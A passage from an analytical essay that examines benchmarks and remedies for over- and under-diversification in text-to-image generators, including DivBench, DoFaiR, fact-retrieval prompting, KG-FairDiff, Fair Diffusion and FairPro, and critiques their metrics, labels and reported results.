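| "ceo" | only men | 1 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| "ceo" | men and women | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The same calculation for race gives larger penalties. If all 100 CEOs are Western, recall is 1/4 and F1 is 0.4. If the Vikings come in all four races, precision is 1/4 and F1 is again 0.4. F1 thus penalizes female popes and all-male CEOs equally, which is a value judgement that not everyone has to share. A publisher of history textbooks would presumably give precision more weight, and an advertising agency might prefer recall.

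The table relies on a guess about how the labels from 100 images combine into one score, because Friedrich and colleagues do not specify that step. They can't have scored each image separately and averaged the results. A portrait of one CEO shows at most one gender, so recall would be 1/2 however varied the set was. But the table's simple rule is awkward too, because one woman among 100 popes halves precision, just as fifty would. Even if all the popes were men, a classifier that misread 1% of men as women would find at least one woman in 63% of such sets. Almost every generator did well on precision, so either LLaVA made very few mistakes on these prompts or the scoring somehow discounts rare labels.

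Recall has the same problem in reverse, because the rule in the table gives full marks to a set of 99 male CEOs and one female CEO. The skew score that Bansal and colleagues used for their ethical phrases would give that set 0.98, where 1 means that only one gender appears. Anyone aiming for a particular distribution, such as an even split or that of the real workforce, needs a measure like this as well as recall.

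The averages also include perfect scores that are trivial to achieve. On an open prompt every label is correct, so precision is always perfect. On a prompt with one permitted value, recall is perfect as soon as that value appears. Reporting precision for the 40 fixed prompts separately from recall for the 20 open ones would be more informative, but Friedrich and colleagues publish a combined score for gender and race.

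### What the audit found

Friedrich and colleagues ran DivBench on nine generators: four versions of Stable Diffusion, two of FLUX.1, DALL·E 3, Imagen 3 and Adobe's Firefly. Nearly all had high precision and low recall. By default, they seldom drew a female pope, but they also drew a narrow range of people for the open prompts.

Firefly was the exception, with the highest recall of the nine and noticeably lower precision. That is the pattern to expect from a product that diversifies people without adjusting enough for the prompt. Firefly also had the highest F1, ahead of DALL·E 3, which came second mainly because of its precision. A generator that makes Gemini's kind of mistake can therefore still get the highest combined score if the other generators' images have too little diversity.

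Both the original and revised versions of the study present these results as bar charts without printed values, so only the ranking is usable. The audit also doesn't isolate the image models, because Firefly, DALL·E 3 and Imagen 3 are commercial systems whose makers may add steps between the prompt and the picture. Imagen 3 had high precision and low recall, the opposite of what Gemini's users saw in February 2024. Google may have removed the tuning before the audit, or the tuning may have belonged to the Gemini app and never to the image model, and the audit can't show which.

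DALL·E 3 rarely over-diversifies on DivBench but shows too many races on DoFaiR. The two tests use quite different prompts. DivBench uses prompts for one familiar figure, such as a nun, while DoFaiR uses prompts for a crowd at an event that the model may have little information about. A system could therefore pass one test and fail the other, and users type both kinds of prompt.

### Labels open to dispute

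DivBench has only 60 prompts, so even a few doubtful labels matter. Friedrich and colleagues list every prompt and the attribute that is fixed for each, but not the permitted values.

DivBench treats race as fixed for "Roman legionary", but it should permit several values. If "Western" is the only correct label, a generator loses points for drawing a North African legionary, who could well have existed. A Syrian legionary has no correct label at all, because none of LLaVA's four categories covers people from the Middle East. The same gap affects "sheikha" and probably "desert nomad", for which DivBench also fixes race.

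Classifying "Olympic medal winner" as a fixed-race prompt is harder to defend, because athletes of every race have won Olympic medals. It belongs with the open prompts, but both the original and revised versions list it under fixed race. "Suffragette" is in the same column, although Sophia Duleep Singh, one of the best-known British suffragettes, was of Indian descent. The open label for "sumo wrestler" is questionable for the opposite reason. Professional sumo admits only men, so the label makes sense only if the prompt also covers amateurs.

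A wrong label can bias scores as well as add noise. When DivBench treats an open attribute as fixed, a generator loses precision by varying it. A varied generator like Firefly loses the most, so part of its poor precision may come from the labels rather than its pictures. Scores for individual prompts would show whether this is the case, but the charts show only totals.

DivBench also treats only one attribute of each fixed prompt as fixed, even when the prompt implies two. A maharani is by definition Indian and a woman, but DivBench fixes only her race, so a generator could draw her as a man without penalty. Because DivBench fixes only gender for "wehrmacht soldier", Gemini's Black Wehrmacht soldiers would pass the test.

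Any one label affects DoFaiR's results less than DivBench's because DoFaiR has ten times as many race entries as DivBench has prompts. DoFaiR also allows several groups per entry, so it could represent the legionaries properly if it covered periods that early.

### Reading race and gender from generated faces

Both benchmarks use software to label the race and gender of the people in the pictures. With real people, a researcher can at least compare those labels with how they describe themselves, but a person in a generated picture has no ancestry or identity to report. Luccioni, Akiki and colleagues point out in *Stable Bias* that common definitions of diversity rest on the social categories of real people, which makes synthetic images difficult to evaluate. Wan and colleagues accordingly say that their labels describe visible traits, not anyone's social identity.

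Classifying race from faces is reasonable, but it works better for some categories than others. "Latino" covers people of European, African and indigenous American descent, and no facial feature separates all of them from everyone else. If a generator draws a Mexican revolutionary correctly and FairFace classifies him as white, DoFaiR counts the picture as wrong. LLaVA's four categories avoid this problem by leaving out Latino, but they force Latino and Middle Eastern faces into groups where they don't belong. Both benchmarks also use only two gender categories.

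A classifier is more likely to make an error on a group picture, because there are more faces to misread. Suppose it identifies race correctly for 95% of faces, and a picture shows ten white men. The chance that it misreads at least one face is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, and each mistake can add a race that isn't in the picture. IDA then falls and FDD rises, as they would if the generator had over-diversified. DDA is much less sensitive to these errors, because misreading one face out of ten doesn't change which group is the most common. This is some reason to take the fall in DALL·E 3's DDA for race seriously, even though it is smaller than the fall in IDA.

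The surroundings of a face can also mislead a classifier. Wan and colleagues warn that FairFace may pick up spurious features. LLaVA is exposed to more of them because it receives the whole picture, including the clothes and the setting. It might label a woman in papal vestments as male because the popes in its training data were men. A benchmark that used LLaVA would then miss the error it was meant to detect. Friedrich and colleagues acknowledge that such models have biases and may make mistakes, but they do not estimate how many.

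Measurement also depends on image quality. When Wan and colleagues gave Stable Diffusion the longer prompts that their fact-based remedy requires, it produced distorted faces that FairFace had trouble detecting, so they continued with only DALL·E 3.

Comparing two versions of the same system is safer than relying on absolute scores, because a classifier that misclassifies some faces will do so both with and without the diversity phrase. But the errors may not cancel completely, because a phrase that adds more Latino or Middle Eastern faces also adds more of the faces that are hard to classify.

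Researchers could correct for much of this by having people label a sample of the generated faces. Suppose the classifier labels a share a of the men as women and a share b of the women as men. If it reports that a share q of the faces are women, the better estimate is

(q − a) / (1 − a − b).

If a classifier mislabels 5% of men as women and 5% of women as men, a set of popes that it reads as 5% women probably contains none, and a reading of 14% means about 10%. The volunteers who checked DoFaiR reviewed only the historical labels, not FairFace's readings, so nobody can correct its published scores this way. The error rates would also have to come from pictures like the ones being tested, since a classifier that does well on modern portraits may do worse on people in powdered wigs.

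## Retrieving facts before changing the prompt

Wan and colleagues designed Fact-Augmented Intervention (FAI) to supply the facts that a blanket diversity phrase leaves out. The image model receives those facts as an instruction, along with the diversity phrase.

### From a question to an instruction

Suppose a user requests an image of the Founding Fathers at the signing of the Declaration of Independence, and the system adds "from diverse racial groups". The simpler version, FAI-VK ("verbalized knowledge"), prompts a language model for the racial distribution of the Founding Fathers at that event. The model generates an answer from what it learned in training, then condenses it into an instruction for an image generator.

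FAI-RK ("retrieved knowledge") looks for evidence first:

1. GPT-4o writes six search queries, three about which race was the most numerous and three about which races were present at all.
2. The program adds a query for each of the benchmark's seven races, asking whether any people of that race were among the Founding Fathers.
3. It runs all 13 queries through Google and keeps the five best-matching Wikipedia excerpts for each.
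4. A language model reads the excerpts, reasons step by step about the distribution, and condenses its conclusion into an instruction.
5. The program joins the instruction to the prompt, which still contains the diversity phrase.

For the signers, a correct instruction would ask for white faces only. The image model therefore gets conflicting requests for white signers and for "diverse racial groups", and the method works only to the extent that the model follows the specific request over the general one. A product could delete the diversity phrase whenever the facts settle which groups should appear. Wan and colleagues did not test that, so their results don't show how much keeping the phrase reduces accuracy.

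The wording of the instruction probably matters too. Huang and colleagues left the list of possible groups out of their test prompts for image models because these models may draw groups that a prompt merely mentions. An instruction that says "no Black or Asian signers" could therefore backfire, so it is safer to name only the people who were there.

### Results with DALL·E 3

Wan and colleagues tested both versions on DALL·E 3 with DoFaiR, their benchmark of historical groups. They also had a language model work on the diversity prompt with the instruction "Think step by step" but no request for facts. The table shows accuracy for involved groups (IDA, in percent), which falls when a picture adds a group that was absent or omits one that was present.

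| Setting | Race, "from diverse…" | Race, "irrespective of…" | Gender, "from diverse…" | Gender, "irrespective of…" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No diversity phrase | 64.90 | 64.90 | 78.36 | 78.36 |
| Phrase alone | 56.63 | 56.39 | 71.68 | 69.72 |
| Phrase and reasoning | 64.81 | 62.92 | 70.00 | 71.83 |
| Phrase and FAI-VK | 66.09 | 60.89 | 80.22 | 78.08 |
| Phrase and FAI-RK | 68.55 | 69.46 | 77.50 | 79.25 |

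For race, Wikipedia retrieval did best. It scored 12 or 13 points higher than the diversity phrase alone, depending on the phrase, and about 4 points higher than DALL·E 3 with no diversity phrase. The study's headline improvement of over 22% is the first of these gains in relative terms. Accuracy for the most numerous race also rose, by 6 points with one phrase and 9 with the other, which supports the result because a single misread face seldom changes that score.

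The language model's memory was less reliable on race. FAI-VK more than recovered the accuracy lost to "from diverse racial groups", but only about half of that lost to the "irrespective of" phrase. On gender, both versions restored accuracy to roughly its level without a phrase. Wan and colleagues' conclusion that FAI beats the untreated model is too broad, because averaged over the two phrases, FAI-VK scores below the untreated model on race (63.5 against 64.9) and FAI-RK only ties with it on gender.

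The gender scores also seem to come from an incomplete set of pictures. With two genders, each picture scores 0, 50 or 100% on IDA, so only certain numbers of pictures can produce a given average to two decimals. Together, the published gender averages fit at most 134 pictures for the untreated model and at most 106 for FAI-RK with either phrase, but the benchmark has 156 gender entries. Wan and colleagues do not explain the difference. DALL·E 3 may have refused some prompts, or FairFace, which classifies the faces, may have found none in some pictures. In either case, the rows cover somewhat different events, so a gap of 2 or 3 points on gender means little.

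### Why reasoning was not enough

In one of Wan and colleagues' examples, the language model correctly established that only men had taken part in the event, but then planned how to change this because the prompt included a request for diversity. FAI uses a separate query for the historical question and omits the diversity phrase, so the phrase can't influence the answer.

FAI-VK and plain reasoning both rely on a model's memory, so comparing them shows roughly how much changing the question helps. It helps a lot on gender, where FAI-VK scores 80.22 and 78.08 against 70.00 and 71.83 for reasoning. There is no overall gain on race, since FAI-VK is 1.3 points ahead with one phrase and 2 points behind with the other. Perhaps a language model can easily recall that a parliament was all male but is less precise about the races in a crowd.

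Plain reasoning also did better than Wan and colleagues' account suggests. When the prompt included "from diverse racial groups", reasoning brought race accuracy to within a tenth of a point of the untreated model. With the corresponding gender phrase, it got the majority gender right 86.54% of the time, the highest figure for any DALL·E 3 setting, but its accuracy for involved groups stayed low. You would expect this combination if the pictures correctly showed mostly men but added a few women who had not been there.

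Wikipedia alone doesn't explain FAI-RK's advantage over FAI-VK, because only the FAI-RK prompt includes an instruction to think step by step. A fair comparison would give both versions the same instruction.

Shared errors may also inflate FAI-RK's scores on DoFaiR. FAI-RK retrieves facts by nearly the same procedure that produced DoFaiR's labels, writing queries the same way and searching only Wikipedia. If the search finds a misleading passage, the label and the instruction are likely to share the error, and a picture that follows the instruction will count as correct. This probably doesn't explain most of the gain on race. The students who checked the labels for involved races found 7% of them wrong. If each wrong label were off by two races out of seven, shared errors would account for about 2 points of the 12- or 13-point gain. But the students worked mainly from the same passages, so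 the true error rate may be higher.

### Does the method preserve diversity?

Wan and colleagues claim that FAI makes pictures more factual "while preserving diversity". Their published scores allow a partial check. Let e be the average number of groups that a picture wrongly adds, m the number it wrongly omits, and n the number of categories. IDA depends on the sum of the two errors, and FDD, the benchmark's measure of excess diversity, depends on their difference:

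1 − IDA = (e + m) / n

FDD = (e − m) / n

Solving for e and m gives

e = n(1 − IDA + FDD) / 2

m = n(1 − IDA − FDD) / 2.

With the "irrespective of" phrase, the averages per picture are:

| Setting | Races added | Races omitted | Genders added | Genders omitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No diversity phrase | 1.89 | 0.56 | 0.27 | 0.16 |
| Phrase alone | 2.61 | 0.44 | 0.51 | 0.09 |
| Phrase and reasoning | 2.12 | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.06 |
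| Phrase and FAI-VK | 2.29 | 0.45 | 0.32 | 0.12 |
| Phrase and FAI-RK | 1.57 | 0.56 | 0.22 | 0.20 |

Retrieval removed about one wrong race per picture, but more than one and a half remained. Some of those are presumably classification errors by FairFace. Retrieval also raised the number of wrongly omitted races back to its level without the diversity phrase. For gender, wrong additions fell from 51 to 22 per 100 pictures, while wrong omissions rose from 9 to 20. The diversity phrase had evidently added some people who belonged in the scene, and retrieval removed many of them. FAI-RK's gender FDD of 0.94% is close to perfect only because the two kinds of error nearly cancel.

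So the claim is doubtful even for historical groups, and there is no evidence for a prompt like "a doctor", because DoFaiR contains only historical groups. FAI could fail on such a prompt because its standard question is about a group's distribution "in history", and an accurate answer for doctors would be that most were men. If the language model turned that answer into an instruction, the system would undo the diversity phrase on the kind of prompt that needs it. A more careful model might answer that doctors have no single distribution and leave the phrase unchanged.

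The missing experiment would run FAI on open prompts such as "a doctor", generate many pictures for each, and compare their variety with that of pictures made using the diversity phrase alone. The same run should include fixed prompts, so that both tests are done on the same system. A condition with facts but no diversity phrase would show whether the phrase adds anything once the facts are in the prompt.

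No published follow-up seems to do this. Huang and colleagues come closest, but they used their factual and subjective questions to test existing models, including DALL·E 3 and Midjourney, rather than a remedy. Two of the group, Yixin Wan and Kai-Wei Chang, also worked on FAI.

### Looking up values in a database

A system can also retrieve facts from structured data, so a language model doesn't have to interpret passages of text. Friedrich and colleagues, for example, queried Wikidata about the kings of France. Their query requests the gender (property P21) of everyone who held the title (identifier Q842606).

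The DivBench paper used the Wikidata lookup to label its benchmark but did not test it as a remedy. To use it as one, a system would match the noun in the prompt to a Wikidata entry and collect the distinct values of an attribute among the people listed there. It would then switch off the diversity intervention for that attribute if only one value appeared, and leave it on if every value appeared.

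This procedure closely follows the definition of a fixed attribute, because it checks which values occur, not how often. Wikidata lists both male and female nurses, so a nurse's gender would be open, and developers would not have to take a side in the dispute over labour statistics. They could also inspect and store each answer, which is harder with a paragraph that a language model writes for each prompt.

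But a single wrong entry among thousands could make the system treat a fixed attribute as open, so it would need a minimum number or share of entries before it counted a value. The query also can't distinguish an attribute required by a rule from one that has merely been true so far, so it would treat future popes and future US presidents alike.

Coverage is a bigger problem. Wikidata mostly lists notable people, so its Wehrmacht soldiers are largely officers and men who became known for something else, not a representative sample of the millions who served. It also records ethnicity far less often than gender. A lookup would therefore work well for the popes that Gemini got wrong, but poorly for the race of the German soldiers it generated.

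### How retrieval can fail

Retrieved sources may not mention who was present. The prompt that produced DoFaiR's labels allowed the answer "None" when evidence was missing, but FAI-RK's prompt for the demographic distribution does not. Suppose the retrieved passages on the Continental Army, which fought the British in the American Revolution, describe only its white commanders. A language model could easily conclude that the whole army was white, and the picture would then exclude the thousands of Black soldiers who served in it. DoFaiR cannot be used to measure how often this happens, because Wan and colleagues dropped entries for which they found no evidence.

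Historical sources also tend to give more space to leaders than to servants, camp followers or labourers. Language models reproduce this imbalance, and some are less accurate about the past than others. In De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić's comparison with historical statistics, LLaMA-3.2 did almost as well as GPT-4o, but the average errors of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Qwen2.5 were about 50% and 65% larger. Those are 2024 models, and newer ones may do better, but FAI-VK would still depend on which model the developer chose.

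Retrieval can also return irrelevant passages. A search on the race of the Founding Fathers might return a passage about the cast of *Hamilton*, and FAI has no separate step to check that a passage concerns the right people. For obscure events, one search may not be enough. *Gen-Searcher* (2026) trains an agent to search the web repeatedly and read what it finds before generating an image, because the necessary information often isn't all on one page.

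*Search Beyond What Can Be Taught* (2026) reports that running a search for every prompt made the results worse for a substantial fraction of prompts, and it treats when to search as something the system has to learn. FAI, as Wan and colleagues tested it, has no step for deciding whether to search. This matters most for open prompts, where looking up a group's past composition may do more harm than good.

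FAI-RK also adds cost and delay. A question about race requires 13 searches and two calls to a language model before the image model starts, while FAI-VK needs only one call. Storing the answers for common subjects such as popes would avoid much of that cost and delay. Companies care about speed, which influenced OpenAI's choice of prompt rewriter for DALL·E 3.

Finally, the image model may be unable to use the facts. Wan and colleagues suspect that Stable Diffusion 2.0 drew distorted faces from FAI's prompts because it handles long text poorly. Its text encoder also processes only 77 tokens (words or parts of words), so an instruction near the end of a long prompt might have no effect on the image. A short instruction such as "all white men" would avoid both problems, and generators built around a language model should handle long prompts better.

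Even a short, clear request may have little effect on an image generator's strong defaults. When De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić asked Stable Diffusion XL for photorealistic pictures of the seventeenth century, the share that looked like engravings fell only from 93% to 83%. This example concerns visual style rather than demographics, but retrieved facts have to overcome the same kind of default.

### Retrieval used to add diversity

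FAI retrieves facts to limit diversity, whereas *KG-FairDiff* (2026) describes a system that retrieves them to diversify a prompt. This system takes its facts from a knowledge graph, a collection of about 1,200 hand-checked statements in the form subject, relation, object. Some statements record stereotypes about occupations and groups, others contradict those stereotypes, and a third kind links clothing, customs and other details to particular cultures.

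For each prompt, the system retrieves the five statements closest to it in meaning, and GPT-4o uses them to rewrite the prompt. GPT-4o then scores the rewrite from 0 to 1 for bias, inclusiveness and cultural fit. The system accepts the rewrite if it scores at least 0.75 and its similarity to the user's original prompt is at least 0.80. Otherwise it tries again, up to five times. According to the published algorithm, it uses the last version even if it fails.

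GPT-4o therefore scores its own writing. Its instructions differ for the two tasks, but it may still miss the same biases in both, and the score has not been shown to reflect what appears in the images. *KG-FairDiff* acknowledges both weaknesses. The loop also doesn't check any generated images, so the separate tests on finished images are the only evidence that the system works.

Those tests used 100 prompts covering 50 occupations, with ten images per prompt from each of eight generators. One measure is the effective number of groups, exp(H), where H is the entropy of the groups' shares. For FairFace's seven races it runs from 1, when everyone is of the same race, to 7, when all are equally common. The results for race, starting with the least varied generator, were:

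| Generator | Original prompts | Rewritten prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-VL-2512 | 1.56 | 2.82 |
| SD 3.5 Large | 2.21 | 2.63 |
| Zimage | 2.82 | 2.88 |
| SD Lightning | 3.38 | 3.92 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 3.55 | 3.28 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.73 | 3.19 |
| GPT-Image-1 | 3.97 | 3.52 |
| GPT-5-image | 3.97 | 3.52 |

The system made the four least varied generators more varied and the four most varied ones less varied. This contradicts *KG-FairDiff*'s conclusion that the system reduces bias consistently across all eight. The results for GPT-Image-1 and GPT-5-image also match almost everywhere, which suggests a copying error, so variety may have fallen in only three independent cases. The largest gains were on an earlier Stable Diffusion model, where the rewriting reduced racial imbalance far more than MinorityPrompt, a rival method that steers generators towards images they seldom produce.

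*KG-FairDiff* reports setbacks on two generators. With SD 3.5 Large, the overall gender split moved from about 54:46 to 68:32, but the average imbalance within each prompt shrank, so a user who asked for several pictures of one occupation would probably have seen slightly more variety. With Gemini 3 Pro, the effective number of combinations of race, gender and age fell from 20.15 to 13.78. *KG-FairDiff* suggests that the generators' own diversity filters conflicted with the rewritten prompts, and that the retrieved cultural details were sometimes incompatible with each other.

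It is also unclear how much the knowledge graph contributes, because the study doesn't test GPT-4o rewriting the prompts without the graph. *KG-FairDiff* argues that the graph matters because results changed with the model used to find relevant statements. But in the published table, the rewriting model changes along with it, so either change could be responsible.

For "a female nurse", the system keeps "female" and varies only the other attributes. It does not protect attributes that are fixed by fact but left out of the prompt. All popes have been men, but "a pope" doesn't specify a gender, so the system would aim for an even split. The tests could not have caught this mistake because all the prompts were about occupations chosen from American labour statistics.

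## Having a language model decide which attributes are open

A developer can have a language model sort the attributes in each prompt into fixed and open ones, then apply the diversity intervention only to the open ones. For a picture of a pope, for example, gender should be treated as fixed, and most language models can identify that without searching the web.

Friedrich and colleagues tested this idea in DivBench, where the language model gives an explicit answer for gender and for race. *Aligned but Stereotypical?* (Park, An and colleagues, 2025) uses a looser method called FairPro, in which the language model writes a new fairness instruction for every prompt but never lists which attributes are open.

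### Completing a sentence about a face

Friedrich and colleagues ask Llama 3, a language model from Meta, to complete a sentence about whoever the prompt names. For "pope", the sentence states that the face of a pope "is that of a [gender attributes] person from [racial attributes] descent". A good completion for "pope" has only "male" in the first slot, while a good one for "ceo" lists both genders and several races. The program stores each completion as a dictionary of attributes and values. Because a language model's answers vary from run to run, the program collects several dictionaries and takes a majority vote.

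Voting reduces random errors but not consistent ones. Suppose the program collects five independent completions. If each has an 80% chance of being right, the majority is right 94% of the time. If each has only a 40% chance, the majority is right 32% of the time, which is worse than a single completion.

The sentence is a plain question about a face and doesn't mention diversity. This is an advantage because a request for diversity distorted the language model's reasoning in Wan and colleagues' tests.

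However, whether an attribute is open or fixed depends on what the face could be, and the wording "The face of a nurse is that of a…" encourages Llama 3 to give the typical answer. If it usually answered "female", the vote would fix the gender of nurses, and the system would go back to drawing only women. Llama 3 can also fill a slot with a list, though, and the variety in the resulting pictures suggests that it often did. It would be safer to ask Llama 3 whether a nurse can be a man.

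The sentence can also describe only one kind of person. This is enough for DivBench, where every prompt is a short description such as "detective" or "nun". For a prompt such as "a pope greeting nurses in 2060", a program would first have to identify the people and complete a sentence for each.

### Steering with a coin toss

The dictionary can control the picture in two ways. One is to leave the prompt alone and steer the image model, using Fair Diffusion's guidance. The guidance changes the image model's estimates of the noise in the unfinished picture:

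1. At each step, the model estimates the noise once without the prompt and once with it.
2. The program exaggerates the difference between the two estimates, which pulls the picture towards the prompt. Ordinary diffusion models already do this.
3. Fair Diffusion adds a push towards one short description, such as "female person", and away from another, such as "male person".
4. A random draw for each picture decides which description to promote.

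In symbols, the adjusted estimate is

ε(z) + s · [ε(z, p) − ε(z)] + γ(z, e),

where z is the unfinished picture, p the prompt, s the strength of the pull towards the prompt, and γ the push from the descriptions e. The prompt does not appear in the last term, so the program pushes a pope towards "female person" just as it would a firefighter.

In *Fair Diffusion*, Friedrich, Brack and colleagues (2023) counted this independence as a strength, because adding a gender word to a prompt takes some understanding of language and their guidance needs none. They generated 250 pictures for each of about 150 occupations and grouped the occupations by whether the training images showed more women or more men. With guidance, the median share of women in the generated pictures was between 46% and 54% in both groups. The guidance also changed a person's apparent gender while leaving most of the picture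 unchanged.

Those strengths are a problem when the prompt is "pope". The coin toss pushes about half the pictures towards "female person". A push that can overcome Stable Diffusion's tendency to draw male firefighters may well overcome its tendency to draw male popes too, and because the rest of the picture stays the same, the result is a convincing woman in papal vestments. Errors are more frequent with race, since a random draw from four groups gives a Viking the right one only a quarter of the time. The coin toss can also contradict attributes the user stated, by pushing "a female data engineer" towards "male person".

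The context-aware version tosses the coin only for attributes that the dictionary leaves open. The language model replaces the original design's lookup table of biased concepts, which someone had to fill in by hand.

### Writing the answer into the prompt

The other way to use the dictionary is to write its values into the prompt. "A pope" might become "a male pope", and "a CEO" might become "a female CEO of East Asian descent" in one picture and "a male CEO of African descent" in the next.

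Friedrich and colleagues compared both context-aware methods with random steering on Stable Diffusion 3.5, using the unmodified model and Adobe's Firefly as baselines. As in their audit of nine generators, only the order of the scores is certain. Prompt rewriting scored highest on precision, which falls with over-diversification, and context-aware steering came second. Random steering and Firefly had lower precision because they changed attributes that should have stayed fixed. Rewriting also scored highest on recall, which falls with under-diversification, followed by Firefly and context-aware steering. All three had much higher recall than the unmodified model.

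Rewriting therefore did best on both halves of the double test. It even had higher precision than the unmodified model, which had no diversity intervention that could introduce errors, probably because a prompt such as "a male pope" specifies what the image model would otherwise have to infer. The rewriter adds variety and also supplies facts, as retrieval does, but with fewer resources.

This is encouraging, but it comes from 60 prompts and one image model. The same people wrote the sentence for Llama 3 and chose the prompts and labels, so the test suits the method unusually well. All the prompts name a single figure, and many are famous types that will appear in any language model's training data. High recall also doesn't guarantee an even mix. But DivBench's doubtful labels, such as the fixed race of an "olympic medal winner", could make the method look worse than it is.

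### A new instruction for every prompt

FairPro is for image generators with a built-in language model. Park and colleagues tested it on SANA 1.5, which contains Google's Gemma 2, and on Qwen-Image, which contains a model from Alibaba's Qwen family. The built-in model reads the user's prompt together with a standing instruction, the system prompt. It passes its internal representation of the text, a set of numbers, to the part that generates the image. Qwen-Image's default system prompt calls for details such as colour, shape and texture and does not mention people.

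FairPro replaces the default system prompt with one for the prompt at hand:

1. The program shows the built-in language model the user's prompt and asks what could go wrong under the default instruction. It mentions stereotypes, a lack of diversity and cultural assumptions as things to look for.
2. The model works through the likely problems. For "an accountant", it noted that accountants often appear as male and middle-aged or older.
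3. In the same call, it writes a new system prompt. The one for the accountant asked for various genders, ages, ethnic backgrounds, body types and abilities.
4. The generator then draws the picture from the new system prompt and the user's unchanged words.

This requires no further training or second model, only one extra call to a model that is already loaded. Unlike Friedrich and colleagues' method, it doesn't separate open attributes from fixed ones or sample a specific value for each picture. A request for "various genders" doesn't specify whether a given picture should show a man or a woman.

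Unlike KG-FairDiff, FairPro also doesn't explicitly tell the language model to keep what the user stated. Its instructions do ask for "accurate" descriptions, and Park and colleagues intend the new system prompt to preserve the user's meaning. In their example images for "A female data engineer", the engineers vary in ethnicity but are all women.

### What the bias score measures

Park and colleagues tested FairPro on 1,024 prompts of their own. They call this benchmark COMPBIAS, although the workshop version, *Aligned but Stereotypical?* (2026), uses the name SysBiasBench. It has four sets of 256 prompts:

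- Occupation: "A CEO".
- Simple: an occupation and one stated attribute, such as "An Asian CEO".
- Context: the same with an activity, such as "An Asian CEO is listening to music".
- Rewritten: occupation prompts that a separate language model, Qwen2.5, expanded into long descriptions.

They generated ten pictures per prompt and had another model, Llama 3.2, label the main person's gender, age, ethnicity and appearance, which mostly means body type. The bias score compares the mix of labels with an even split. If p holds the groups' shares among the ten pictures, u the shares in an even split, and N is the number of groups, the score for one attribute of one prompt is

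‖p − u‖ / √(1 − 1/N),

where ‖p − u‖ is the straight-line distance between the two. A score of 1 means that all ten pictures show the same group, and 0 means an exactly even split. Park and colleagues average the scores over prompts and attributes.

With only ten pictures, even an ideal generator would rarely score 0, because ten fair coin tosses seldom give exactly five heads. A generator that assigned each person's gender by coin toss would score about 0.25 on average. With more groups, the average is closer to 0.3. The usable part of the scale therefore runs from roughly 0.3 to 1.

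An even split is also a poor target for age. Park and colleagues attribute the high age scores to the occupations, which steer the pictures towards adults. An anesthesiologist, for example, has to be an adult and is unlikely to be very young after medical school and specialist training. Some of the measured age bias therefore accurately reflects the occupation.

### How much FairPro helps

Park and colleagues removed parts of FairPro one at a time to see which mattered. The table gives the results on the occupation prompts. Alignment is the CLIP score, which measures how well a picture matches its prompt, so higher is better.

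| Setting | Bias, SANA 1.5 | Bias, Qwen-Image | Alignment, SANA 1.5 | Alignment, Qwen-Image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default system prompt | 0.857 | 0.859 | 0.275 | 0.277 |
| No system prompt | 0.847 | 0.845 | 0.269 | 0.272 |
| Fixed fairness prompt | 0.872 | 0.880 | 0.275 | 0.277 |
| FairPro without the user's prompt | 0.842 | 0.849 | 0.273 | 0.277 |
| FairPro without step-by-step reasoning | 0.816 | 0.823 | 0.269 | 0.273 |
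| FairPro in two calls | 0.791 | 0.801 | 0.267 | 0.274 |
| FairPro | 0.746 | 0.804 | 0.262 | 0.277 |

The fixed fairness prompt made both generators more biased, although Park and colleagues describe its effect as a minimal reduction. The language model had to write this fair instruction without access to the user's prompt and without reasoning about possible biases. Of the settings in the table, it is the closest to blanket diversification. The increases are small and have no error estimates, so the safest reading is that a general appeal to fairness did not reduce bias.

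Access to the prompt made more difference than step-by-step reasoning. A model that had the prompt but didn't reason step by step reduced bias by about 0.04, while one that reasoned about bias without the prompt reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.015. The full method reduced it by 0.111 on SANA and 0.055 on Qwen-Image. This supports fitting the intervention to the prompt, although all the prompts in this test leave gender and ethnicity open.

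Much of the gender skew remains. With two genders, the average share of the majority gender among a prompt's ten pictures is (1 + bias score) / 2. Over all four sets of prompts, SANA's gender score fell from 0.906 to 0.771, so the majority share fell from about 95% to 89%. Qwen-Image's score fell from 0.925 to 0.816, so its majority share fell from about 96% to 91%. A user who asks for ten botanists will still typically get about nine of the same gender. Fair Diffusion's coin toss brought typical occupations close to an even split, though on an older model and with a different classifier. The lack of a coin toss here is a plausible reason for the difference.

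The improvement is also less uniform than Park and colleagues claim. They ran FairPro on 100 prompts from TIBET, an earlier bias benchmark, and reported lower bias on every attribute for both generators, but their table shows slight increases for Qwen-Image on age, from 0.8773 to 0.8780, and on appearance, from 0.7944 to 0.8027. Its average bias still fell, from 0.8465 to 0.8210.

### Did the pictures keep what the user stated?

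The bias score leaves out any attribute that the user stated. For "An Asian CEO", it covers gender, age and appearance but not ethnicity. That makes sense, because an even spread of ethnicities would be wrong for this prompt, but a generator could ignore the word "Asian" without affecting its score. The bias results therefore can't show that FairPro leaves stated attributes alone. Park and colleagues don't separately count how often it does, and the female data engineers are a single example.

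The alignment scores faintly suggest that FairPro may lose some attributes stated in the prompt. On Qwen-Image, FairPro left alignment unchanged for three of the four sets but lowered it from 0.297 to 0.291 on the simple set. On SANA, alignment fell on all four sets, with the largest drop on the simple set, from 0.296 to 0.279. A lost attribute would affect the score most in a prompt as short as "Asian CEO", where the stated attribute is half the text. The differences are tiny, and the CLIP scores may reflect something else, such as a changed background, but they are a reason to check whether stated attributes are being lost.

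The check would take little work. The simple and context sets contain 512 prompts with a stated attribute, so ten pictures per prompt makes 5,120 pictures for each generator and setting. Llama 3.2 could label that attribute in each picture, and the missing result would be the share of labels that match the prompt.

Facts that the prompt leaves unstated are a bigger risk. COMPBIAS consists of occupations, so it doesn't test FairPro on prompts about a crusade or a conclave. FairPro's instructions ask a small language model to look for a "lack of diversity", and given "a pope", the model could easily write a system prompt that calls for popes of various genders. Like the plain reasoning that failed for Wan and colleagues, FairPro asks the model to consider the facts and the wish for diversity in the same call. A developer could reduce the risk by first asking, in a separate call, which attributes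 the prompt and the facts settle.

DivBench covers history only through a few familiar figures such as "crusader knight", "samurai" and "wehrmacht soldier". A language model may correctly identify popes as men and still be wrong about who was in the crowd at an eighteenth-century riot. In Wan and colleagues' tests, a language model's recall was less reliable on race than on gender. Their benchmark, DoFaiR, would be a much harder test for both methods than any so far.

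### Assumptions that the language model adds

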